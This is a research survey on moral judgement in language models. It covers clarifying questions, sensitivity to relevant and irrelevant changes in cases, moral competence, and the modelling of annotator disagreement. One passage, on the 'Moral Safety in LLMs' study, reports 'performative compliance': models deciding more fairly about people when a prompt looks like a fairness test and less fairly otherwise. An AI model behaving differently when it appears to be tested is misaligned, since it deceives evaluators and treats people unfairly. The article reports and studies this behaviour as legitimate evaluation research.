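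None of these tasks was moral, and language models played the users, but one result matters for moral advice. When the simulated users could correct a mistaken answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because a correction supplied the same information. People can correct a moral verdict only if they know what the model assumed. If the model answers "it's rude, assuming you were free to talk", the user can see that the meeting is relevant, which "it's rude" alone would not show. Corrections come too late if the model has already done something irreversible.

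*SpecEval* (2025) reproduces similar rules that OpenAI published for its models. A model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. It should usually attempt an answer and say what further information would help, unless the request is too unclear or a mistake would be too serious, such as sending someone's ex a text meant for their spouse.

The burden of answering a question also depends on the person. Someone in a hurry may prefer a rough answer, and someone else may not want to tell a chatbot about their marriage. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) therefore trains assistants to limit their questions to the amount of effort users choose to put in.

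There is less evidence on whether models notice that a moral case is incomplete. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked six models and a group of ordinary people what further information they would want before judging. On 12 published cases, raters preferred the answers of four of the models to those of the people. On 12 new cases with irrelevant details mixed in, only Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than the people. These models are now old. The prompt also asked outright for missing information, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have raised it themselves. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) acknowledges a related limit in its tests, which force a choice between two options, so the models can't ask questions.

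### Can anyone list the facts that matter?

Every method so far relies on a person or a model identifying the relevant fact. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million combinations, while the dataset from Rao and colleagues has about five contexts per action. The larger problem is that nobody has a list of the relevant facts.

Kilov and colleagues point out that any real situation has infinitely many possible descriptions. Someone writing a test case includes the details that obviously matter, uses words like "steal" or "save", and leaves out details like the weather and the furniture. A well-written case contains the right context because its writer has already worked out what is relevant, so a model can judge it correctly without doing that work.

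The NormBank dataset sorts contexts under headings fixed in advance, such as setting, role and behaviour. Rao and colleagues object that this is too rigid, and let their models write any context in free text. The context "when you're camping in a field of dry grass", for instance, combines a fact that favours lighting a fire (camping) with one that counts against it (dry grass).

The questions that people wrote for ClarifyDelphi also suggest that a short list of questions would not be enough. For "tipping people decently", one worker asked what the people had done, another asked whether the tipper could afford it, and the others asked about the service or the tipper's habits. More than one worker asked exactly the same question in only 10% of situations. That figure overstates the variety, because three of the five questions about tipping concerned the quality of the service in some way.

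The best reply is that a model, like a person, can learn what kinds of facts matter and apply that to new cases. ClarifyDelphi gives this some support. At least by automatic measures, its questions improved little once the training data passed about 5,000 situations. It could then generate sensible questions about new situations.

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tested the reply more directly with a system called COMETH. They wrote 50 scenarios for each of six actions, such as stealing, euthanasia and lying for one's own benefit, and 101 people labelled them "blame", "neutral" or "support". For each action, COMETH groups the scenarios that drew similar judgements. A language model then describes what each group's scenarios have in common as yes-or-no features, and COMETH learns a weight for each feature. To judge a scenario, COMETH uses these features to pick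 the most likely group and gives that group's most common judgement.

COMETH matched the majority judgement about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models that judged the scenarios directly. The improvement is large, but the language models did no better than chance, since there were three possible answers. The scenarios covered only six actions, so the results give little evidence of how COMETH would handle others.

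The language model may also add facts that the scenario doesn't contain. In the paper's worked example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The extracted features include "armed attacker", but the scenario doesn't mention a weapon or an attack. The system put the scenario in the right group, and the added detail may have helped. Many of the human judges may have pictured an armed attacker too, since 59% of them supported the farmer.

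Generalising will probably work for familiar kinds of facts, especially in language models trained on text about many situations. It is less reliable when a fact changes the verdict in a way the training data didn't cover. Asking the user makes the task easier, because the model needs only the facts of one case, but it can ask specific questions only about facts it has identified as possibly relevant. An open question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" avoids that limit, but it depends on the user recognising what matters and being willing to say it. A user hoping to hear that they did nothing wrong may leave out the three earlier calls from the boss.

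## Do current language models change their verdicts for the right features?

Supplying a fact helps only if the model uses it correctly. Researchers can check this by changing one thing about a case and seeing whether the verdict changes. A model fails if it keeps its verdict when a relevant fact changes, or if it changes its verdict because of an irrelevant detail. These failures need separate tests, because a model that called every act wrong would pass any test that changed only irrelevant details.

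### Changes that move people

MoralExceptQA, from 2022, was an early test of whether language models know when to make exceptions to a rule. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, the models of that time failed to apply rules flexibly in new situations. The same paper presents a larger test called Contextual MoralChoice. It has 302 dilemmas with two options each, one of which breaks a rule such as "do not kill". In one, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variants of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them by hand:

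- The consequentialist variant spells out what breaking the rule would achieve, here preventing innocent deaths and further crimes.
- The emotional variant describes the suffering vividly, with the hostages' screams audible on a recording.
- The relational variant replaces the hostages with "your family".

The researchers measure the effect of a variant by the contextual preference shift:

shift = p(a\* | v(x)) − p(a\* | x)

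Here x is the original dilemma, v(x) is the variant, and a\* is the action that breaks the rule. Each probability is estimated from 60 answers, with ten repetitions for each combination of three phrasings and two option orders. If a model chooses to kill the leader in 12 of 60 answers when the hostages are strangers and in 18 of 60 when they are family, the shift is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

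The researchers tested 22 models in November 2025, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They turned off step-by-step reasoning, but turning it on for two models made little difference. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The table gives average shifts in percentage points, for models on the 108 dilemmas that had all three variants and for people on 20 dilemmas in a survey.

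| | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 open models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 7 closed models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 132 people | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

The researchers conclude that most models respond most strongly to stated consequences, and people to relationships. The order for people is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (4 to 13, 4 to 18 and 5 to 19 points). The participants were also mostly young Europeans who had been told to go with their gut feeling.

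People and models differ more clearly on some individual dilemmas. In one, a military order to stand down left civilians at risk, and all three variants changed people's judgements a lot but hardly changed the models'. The researchers suspect that training models to follow instructions makes them defer to the order. In another, about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people's judgements shifted moderately when the text stated the consequences, while some models reversed their answer completely.

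A shift towards breaking the rule may not be correct. The consequentialist variant adds something relevant, since the gang's future crimes count in favour of stopping its leader. The emotional variant mostly describes suffering that a reader would already have assumed. For the relational variant, philosophers disagree about whether we may do more for our families than for strangers. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't include irrelevant changes for comparison, so some of the shift might have occurred with any change to the text.

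### Agreement on the original case

The researchers also found that how often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas was largely unrelated to whether it shifted on the same variants as people did. GPT-4o-mini had the highest agreement, matching people's overall preference on 13 of the 20 dilemmas. OpenHermes-2.5, a small older model, matched it on only seven, but its shifts on the emotional variants had the highest correlation with people's of any model, at 0.61.

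This is possible because the rate at which a model chooses to break the rule and the change in that rate are separate quantities. On average, 57% of people chose to break the rule in the original dilemmas and 69% did in the relational variants. A model that gave 57% for both would match people on the originals but miss the 12-point shift. One that went from 20% to 32% would get the shift exactly right despite being far off on the originals. In training, too, labels for the original dilemmas don't determine what a model should do when the hostages are family, just as labels for three of the four cells in the poker example didn't determine the effect of lying in a game.

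However, the survey was too small to show how closely any particular model's shifts match people's. About 33 people saw each version of each dilemma, so the measured shift on a single dilemma has a standard error of roughly 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that shifted exactly as people do could therefore have scored poorly. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, and only six of the 66 reported correlations do.

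*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. The researchers changed a few letters or words in each of 30 short descriptions of conduct from earlier psychology experiments to change its meaning. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They then gave the same task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

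| Original | Reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.9 → +0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 → −1.4 | +3.9 → +3.8 |
| Taking a shortcut on a marathon course to win | running on the course to win | −2.5 → +1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | to kill rats | −2.8 → +1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

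Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original versions, but GPT-4o-mini's correlation was only 0.53 on the reworded ones. The rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. The small difference between Llama and Centaur suggests that fine-tuning on millions of human answers did little to make the model more responsive to these changes.

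Schröder and colleagues attribute the results to language models generalising to text with similar wording, whether or not its meaning is similar. Some of their rewordings are absurd, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and a model might reasonably treat those as typing errors, although the instructions said they weren't. But that doesn't explain the marathon example, where GPT-4o-mini rated simply running the race as almost the worst thing anyone could do. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, apart from the fine-tuning that produced Centaur, and more capable models may interpret such sentences more accurately.

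### Changes that should not matter

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested models on everyday conflicts, using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum that supplied the long scenarios in ETHICS. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models judged who was at fault. Some rewrites made trivial changes, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Others changed the point of view, so that "I dated my ex" became "the main person dated their partner". A third group added a persuasive line, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

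The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. The last column gives the share of unedited posts on which the model's verdict varied across three runs.

| Model | Trivial edits | Persuasive lines | Point of view | Unedited, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
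| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of trivial edits as mostly noise, because verdicts differed after 7.5% of these edits on average, below the 8.3% average for unedited posts. This comparison understates the effect of the edits. An unedited post counts towards the last column if any of its three runs differed, whereas an edited post has only one chance to differ from the model's usual verdict. A single extra run on an unedited post would probably differ a third to two thirds as often as the last column shows. For GPT-4.1 that is about 1% to 3%, well below the 7.3% for trivial edits, so these edits probably did change a few verdicts.

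Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. This changes slightly more than style, because people who describe their own quarrels have a motive to leave things out, and a careful judge might allow for that. We would expect models that did so to blame the narrator less once the story was in the third person, but they tended instead to move from blaming one party to blaming both or neither. The researchers also adapted the question to each point of view, which may account for some of the changes.

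A persuasive line can contain real evidence. It makes sense to blame a narrator more if they admit to having reacted this way before. Other changes in verdict are harder to justify. One narrator questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When his closing question about whether he was in the wrong became "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

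The researchers then changed only how they asked for a verdict. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of answers, and moving the instructions to a separate system message changed 22.5%. With no instructions, as when someone types their story into a chatbot, 55% changed, the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth gave no verdict. Another model had to infer these verdicts from free-form advice, and two people who classified a sample of the same replies agreed only 66% of the time. Even so, the drop in blame is large enough to suggest that a multiple-choice benchmark is a poor guide to the answers users get. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that very subtle changes to the labels in a prompt could alter conclusions about a model's moral preferences.

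Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how a model is asked matters more to its verdict than the content of the post. Their results don't quite establish this, because they tested a sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full collection, over half the verdicts blame the other party, and those are by far the most stable. The sample therefore contains a larger share of cases whose verdicts flip easily.

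### Unrelated stories and hidden identities

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added material that had nothing to do with the case, whereas the trivial details in the previous study were at least part of the story. They used 30 short texts and 30 images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. The texts described things like a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. For the dilemmas from MoralChoice, the dataset behind Contextual MoralChoice, they put the text first, then the word "Later", then the dilemma.

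On ambiguous dilemmas, the texts changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Contextual MoralChoice used dilemmas from the same collection, and its supposedly relevant changes mostly produced shifts of 5 to 15 points. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Shaw and colleagues averaged the size of each change regardless of direction, while opposite changes cancel out in Contextual MoralChoice. Shaw and colleagues also used mostly smaller models. Still, it is worrying that an unrelated story can have about as large an effect as learning that the hostages are your family.

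The largest effects were in very small models. When one option was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, adding an unpleasant, unrelated text lowered the probability that Llama-3.2 3B would choose it by 30 points. Most of that drop must have come from adding any unrelated story, because no model's probability was more than 9 points lower with unpleasant texts than with neutral ones. But the mood of the text clearly mattered in a test on 500 situations from the Norm Bank. Unpleasant texts raised the probability that Gemma-3 4B would answer "wrong" by 48 points compared with no text, and by 53 compared with neutral texts. The effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1, the only large model in the main tests.

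Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help, and neither did step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-4B, the only model tested with it. In one case, its written reasoning was that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which could influence the decision. The question was what the user should do, but this reasoning would be sensible only for predicting what the user will do. Language models might confuse the two because they learn from text about how people behave.

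*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested whether somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, make different decisions about a person depending on how they learn that person's race and gender. The prompt either stated these outright or gave a logic puzzle from which the model had to work them out, which nearly all the models did correctly more than 93% of the time. Revealing a person's identity turned decisions against them 4.4 points more often with the puzzle than with the direct statement, but turned decisions in their favour only 0.9 points more often.

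Shafiei and colleagues call this performative compliance, meaning a model behaves fairly when a prompt looks like a fairness test and less fairly when it doesn't. They may well be right, but solving a puzzle could also affect later answers for reasons unrelated to race or gender. Shafiei and colleagues reply that such a general disturbance would move favourable and unfavourable decisions together. But it might not, since the unpleasant texts in the Norm Bank test pushed verdicts mainly in one direction. The effect also varied between models, and GPT-4o and two others treated people slightly better in the puzzle condition.

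All the models in these studies are at least several months old as of December 2026, and some are years old. Newer and larger models seem steadier. The most carefully trained large models changed least in the puzzle test, and the newer closed models in Contextual MoralChoice shifted less than their predecessors. But a model that shifts less when the facts change may just have become more rigid. To tell whether it has become more discerning, researchers would need to make relevant and irrelevant changes to the same cases and compare the effects.

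### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues recommend tests of this kind in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. A model shows competence if it calls a lie acceptable because the lie protects a surprise party, but it shows only performance if it gives the same answer only because the sentence resembles one in its training data.

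The distinction matters because nobody can test a model on every case it will meet, and a model that has been right for relevant reasons is more likely to be right about a new case. Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, told his university's news site, the UAB Reporter (2026), that he doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be.

Haas and colleagues describe three challenges to testing competence. The first is the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data probably includes the standard test questions and experts' commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions designed to catch a model that is guessing what people want to hear. The rewording experiment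 suggests what such questions can reveal, since the models' nearly perfect agreement with people disappeared once the familiar descriptions changed.

The second challenge, moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations can bear on a case at once, and a model has to separate them from irrelevant details. For example, planning a surprise party can excuse a lie to one's spouse, but the day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap proposes test questions in which researchers can add or remove both kinds of detail. Researchers should also vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

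The third problem is pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life, so a detail that is irrelevant in one setting may matter in another. Haas and colleagues suggest that solving this may take a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures, and they don't think a clever test can do it.

Some philosophers would reserve "moral competence" for agents that care about others and can take responsibility for what they do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that current models lack competence in this sense. The definition from Haas and colleagues is more modest and easier to test, although a model's answers can't prove what it based them on. It might have memorised that surprise parties excuse lies, for example, though this is less likely if it judges many new pairs of cases correctly. Kilov and colleagues grade a model's reasoning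 as well as its verdict, but even good reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict.

### Are people the right standard?

Several of these studies compare shifts in a model's verdicts with shifts in people's. That is the right comparison if the aim is to simulate people, as it was for Schröder and colleagues, because a good simulation should make the same mistakes as the people it represents. But people are also swayed by things that have no moral relevance, and an adviser should not copy those mistakes.

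Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful around pleasant smells, such as cinnamon rolls, and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics dispute the validity of such experiments, and these two measured helpfulness, not moral judgement. In a more direct example from the rewording study, people gave "helped a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection" an average rating of +1.8, only 1.6 points below the version in which the man gets across. Presumably many of them misread it, but a model trained to match their ratings would learn to rate pushing someone into traffic as fairly ethical.

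*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* suggests that a model facing a dilemma could decline to answer, apply rules consistently whatever the circumstances, or weigh circumstances roughly as people do. The researchers also found a way to adjust how strongly a model responds to context. They recorded Llama-3.1 8B's internal activity on each original dilemma and its variant, and averaged the differences. Adding a multiple of this average while the model answered made its verdicts shift more with context, and subtracting it made them shift less. These adjustments lowered scores on general benchmarks by about 1 to 3 points. A developer could use the method to make a legal assistant stricter or a personal one more responsive to family ties, but would still have to decide how much family ties should count.

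The survey can't settle that either. Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma, so nobody was asked whether having family among the hostages should make a difference. The researchers found the 12-point shift only by comparing the groups. Researchers would learn more by showing people both versions and asking whether the difference should change the answer. Someone might say that killing the gang's leader to save one's own family is easier to understand but no easier to justify. Others would disagree, but the answers would at least show that the dispute was about whether kinship should count.

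## What can be learned from annotators who disagree?

When annotators disagree about a case, a researcher has to decide what to train the model on. Suppose five annotators read that an employee ignored three calls from the boss during a client meeting. Three answer "wrong" and two answer "acceptable". The researcher can keep the majority's answer, try to work out who was right, keep the proportion of each answer, or record which annotator gave which answer. The sensible choice depends largely on why the annotators disagreed.

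### Carelessness, readings and values

An annotator who disagrees with the others may simply have clicked the wrong button. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025) found that annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks, which is enough to produce a lot of false disagreement. If everyone held the same view of every item and slipped at random, 25% inconsistency would mean that about 15% of all answers were slips, and five annotators would still split 3–2 on about 16% of items. This estimate is rough, because real slips probably cluster on difficult items and people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

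The annotators may also have read the text differently. "Ignored" could mean that the employee let the phone ring, or that they never called back. The instructions can be unclear too, for instance if they don't specify whether "wrong" covers bad manners. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", where an annotator could reasonably mark Berlin as a place or as an organisation. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the instructions from gaps in the item itself, which is useful because rewriting the instructions only fixes the first kind. It also reports that managers often attribute low agreement to annotators' errors, when widespread low agreement is more likely to mean that the instructions or the items leave something out.

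When careful annotators read a text the same way but label it differently, they may disagree about values. Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works on annotator disagreement in *Beyond Consensus*, and cite evidence that people's moral values influence what they find offensive more than their geographic or cultural background does. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) calls this kind of disagreement irreducible because a better-designed task won't remove it.

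These causes are hard to distinguish using only the labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found in a case study that disagreement came mainly from annotators' stable tendencies, such as how strict they were, and not from ambiguous items. But an annotator who says "wrong" unusually often may have high moral standards or may just use the word loosely. Knowing annotators' backgrounds helps only partly. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much of the variation comes from how individuals respond to particular items, more than from annotators' characteristics alone.

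A researcher could also have the annotators talk until they agree. That should clear up misreadings, but *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) warns that aiming for maximum agreement can suppress natural variation in moral judgement.

### Four ways to use a split vote

Majority voting turns the five answers into the single label "wrong", so a 3–2 split produces the same training example as a unanimous vote. It assumes that each case has one right answer and that most annotators will find it.

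**The Dawid–Skene model**, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, also assumes one right answer, but it allows some annotators to be more reliable than others. The right answer is hidden, so the model estimates it together with each annotator's error rates:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses, and estimate how often that person says "acceptable" when the truth is "wrong", and the reverse.
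3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The procedure looks for the error rates that make the observed labels most probable. In symbols, it maximises

Σ_i log Σ_t p(t) Π_j p(y_ij | t, a_j)

where t is the hidden true label of item i, y_ij is the label annotator j gave it, and a_j stands for that annotator's error rates.

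Suppose the three annotators who answered "wrong" are right 60% of the time and the two who answered "acceptable" are right 90% of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the calculation is

- "wrong" is true: 0.6³ × 0.1² = 0.00216
- "acceptable" is true: 0.4³ × 0.9² = 0.05184

The probability that the minority label, "acceptable", is correct is 0.05184 / (0.00216 + 0.05184) = 0.96. If all five annotators were right 80% of the time, the majority label, "wrong", would be correct with a probability of 0.80.

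This method works well when a right answer exists and annotators' mistakes are independent. With moral labels, it can fail to distinguish a dissenter from a careless worker, because it assigns a high error rate to anyone who often departs from the consensus. If the model estimates that someone mislabels more than half of acceptable acts and more than half of wrong ones, their answer of "acceptable" raises the estimated probability that the act is wrong.

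Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested this with simulated data. They created 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related models got worse at recovering the minority's view. Their own model, NUTMEG, infers a hidden label for each group instead of one for everybody, and it recovered most of both groups' views. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a close relative of Dawid–Skene. The simulation favours NUTMEG because it was built on NUTMEG's assumption that everyone in a group shares one opinion.

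**Soft labels** keep the proportion of annotators who gave each answer. The target for the phone call becomes 0.6 for "wrong" and 0.4 for "acceptable", and the loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged with those weights. The model learns how opinion is spread, so the method doesn't require a single right answer. However, it counts annotators' mistakes as opinions. Five annotators are also too few to measure the spread well. If a fifth of the population disagrees with a verdict, five randomly chosen annotators will still be unanimous about a third of the time.

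**Annotator-specific models** keep each label attached to the person who gave it. A shared part of the network processes the text, and a smaller part adjusts the result for each annotator. This smaller part may be a separate output layer for each person, or a list of learned numbers describing each person, as in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023). The model predicts what a given annotator would say. It treats every answer as correct for the person who gave it and does not determine which annotator is right. According to Xu and Jurgens, the most successful models fall between treating annotators as unrelated and treating them as interchangeable, so that what the model learns about one person helps it predict others.

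### Scoring without a single right answer

Suppose one model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.60 for the phone call and another gives it 0.99. Both choose the majority's answer, so they are equally accurate. Cross-entropy against the soft label separates them:

- for 0.60: −(0.6 log 0.60 + 0.4 log 0.40) = 0.67
- for 0.99: −(0.6 log 0.99 + 0.4 log 0.01) = 1.85

Nearly all of the second figure comes from the 40% of annotators whose answer the model gave a probability close to zero. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) describes two alternatives. The Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares, and the soft Brier score adds up the squares of those gaps.

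| Measure | Model that predicts 0.60 | Model that predicts 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | correct | correct |
| Cross-entropy against the majority label | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Cross-entropy against the soft label | 0.67 | 1.85 |
| Manhattan distance | 0 | 0.78 |
| Soft Brier score | 0 | 0.30 |

Lower is better in every row except the one for accuracy. Cross-entropy against the majority label strongly prefers the overconfident model.

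Researchers disagree about which of the other measures to use. A perfect prediction of a 3–2 split has a cross-entropy of 0.67, while a prediction of 0.70 on a unanimous case has one of only 0.36, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean a close match. Cross-entropy also treats equal errors unequally. Predictions of 0.21 and 0.99 are equally far from 0.60, but the first scores 1.03 and the second 1.85.

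The Manhattan distance avoids both problems, but it can reward overconfidence when each case has only one label. Suppose 60% of people would answer "wrong" and we ask one of them at random. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.99 has an average distance of 0.80, which is better than the 0.96 of a model that gives it 0.60. Under cross-entropy or the Brier score, the model that predicts 0.60 would still score better on average.

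### Scruples and the best achievable score

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) was the first large attempt to learn the distribution of moral opinion. It collected 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgements from the Reddit forum that also supplied the long scenarios in ETHICS. Voters could blame the anecdote's writer, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. The median anecdote had eight votes. ETHICS discarded most of the divisive posts, but Lourie and colleagues kept them and trained models to predict how the votes would divide.

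That raises the question of what a good score would be. On a story that splits people 60–40, someone who knew the exact proportions could still guess a random voter's answer only 60% of the time. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the score of an imaginary oracle that knows the true shares for every story but not which votes were actually cast. They never observe the true shares, so they work back from the votes:

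1. Treat each story's votes as a random sample from unknown shares.
2. Use all the stories together to learn how divided opinion usually is.
3. Combine this with each story's own votes to get a range of plausible shares for that story. A story with three votes gets a wide range and one with hundreds gets a narrow one.
4. Calculate the oracle's average score over those ranges.

In simulations where the researchers knew the oracle's true cross-entropy, the estimate was off by about 1% at most, even with three annotators per story.

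On the anecdotes, the best possible cross-entropy was estimated at 0.74. The best model, based on RoBERTa, scored 1.03, while giving all five answers equal probability scores 1.61. The researchers also had crowd workers choose the less ethical of two short actions. On that task the model scored 0.57, much closer to the best possible score of 0.50. The researchers suggest that the main difficulty was following a long story rather than making basic moral judgements. Current models read long stories far better than RoBERTa did, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method of estimating the best possible score is still useful.

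Keeping all the votes helped only a little. On the development set, RoBERTa's cross-entropy fell from 1.043 with majority labels to 1.027 with soft labels, closing about 5% of the gap to the estimated best score. This probably understates the benefit, because the researchers had already corrected every model for overconfidence before scoring it. Treating each vote as a separate training example did no better than using majority labels, perhaps because a few stories with thousands of votes then dominated the training.

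Lourie and colleagues also pointed out that a predicted probability of 0.5 is ambiguous. It can mean that people are evenly divided, or that everyone agrees but the model cannot predict on which answer. They replaced the model's last layer with one that outputs a positive number for each answer, and these numbers determine how likely each possible split of opinion is. With two answers, the numbers 50 and 50 mean that opinion is almost certainly split near the middle, while 0.1 and 0.1 mean that it is probably close to unanimous, in an unknown direction. In both cases, the average predicted share for each answer is 0.5. The ordinary models tested on ETHICS could not represent this difference, which may be one reason their uncertainty was a poor guide to which posts were contested.

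### Learning Moral Diversity

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) modelled individual annotators using 35,108 tweets, each labelled by three to eight of 23 trained annotators. The annotators marked whether a tweet expressed any of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), and whether it expressed the virtue or the corresponding vice, such as care or harm. They did not judge whether conduct was right or wrong.

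The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, and added an "annotator layer". The simpler version of this layer learns three adjustments for each annotator, one each for the "virtue", "vice" and "absent" scores, and applies them to every tweet. The same method could be applied to the phone call, with two possible answers. If the shared part of the model scored "wrong" 0.4 points above "acceptable", the probability of "wrong" would be 60%. With a point added for a strict annotator it would be 80%, and with a point subtracted for a lenient one it would be 35%. The more flexible version gives each annotator separate weights on 256 features of the text, so two people can respond differently to one tweet and alike to another.

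The table shows how well each model predicted individual annotators' labels. The F1 score, here out of 100, is high when a model finds most of the cases in a class and wrongly includes few others. The researchers averaged it over the three classes so that the very common "absent" label wouldn't dominate.

| Moral concern | No annotator layer | Simple layer | Flexible layer | Gain from the flexible layer |
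|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

A gain of 10 points is substantial, and it was largest for authority and purity, two of the three concerns on which annotators agreed least. So a good part of the disagreement was predictable, which it would not be if it came from random mistakes.

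It is less clear that the model learned moral perspectives. When the researchers replaced the simple layer's learned numbers with a count of how often each annotator used each label, the model did about as well. The simple layer may have learned mostly that some people apply moral labels more freely than others. Some groups of annotators also never labelled the same tweets, so an annotator's identity may have given the flexible model information about the tweets as well as the person.

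The advantage disappeared when Ren and colleagues needed one label per tweet. They had the model predict all 23 annotators' answers, averaged the probabilities and took the most likely class. Against the combined human labels, the simple layer did about as well as ordinary BERT trained on those labels, but the flexible layer did substantially worse. They explain that averaging requires the model to guess how annotators would label kinds of tweets they had never seen, which adds noise. They rightly suggest that a high score on combined labels can hide a great deal of variation between people, but many applications need a single answer, and their method is not yet a good way to get one.

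### Predicting who will disagree, and about what

Sometimes it would be enough to know that a case is divisive, so that a researcher can collect more labels for it or a moderator can ask further questions. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to identify divisive cases. The data came from a collection of 9,324 arguments on controversial topics, in which annotators had marked the values behind each argument, such as achievement or personal security. The study used eight values and the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. An argument counted as divisive for a value unless all four agreed on whether the value applied.

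One way to predict whether annotators will disagree is to train models to predict each annotator's labels, then check whether the predictions differ. This gave average F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.36 (out of 1), below the 0.51 from random guessing. Models trained directly to predict disagreement scored 0.65 to 0.80.

Modelling the annotators was worse than guessing, possibly because taking each person's most likely answer hides disagreement. Suppose each of the four annotators has an independent 30% chance of marking a value. The most likely answer for each is "no", so the model predicts agreement, but the chance that all four agree is only 0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴, or about 25%. Using the full probabilities instead might make the approach work. The comparison was also a little unfair, because the researchers balanced the training data for the direct models by adding paraphrases, which they couldn't do for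 the others.

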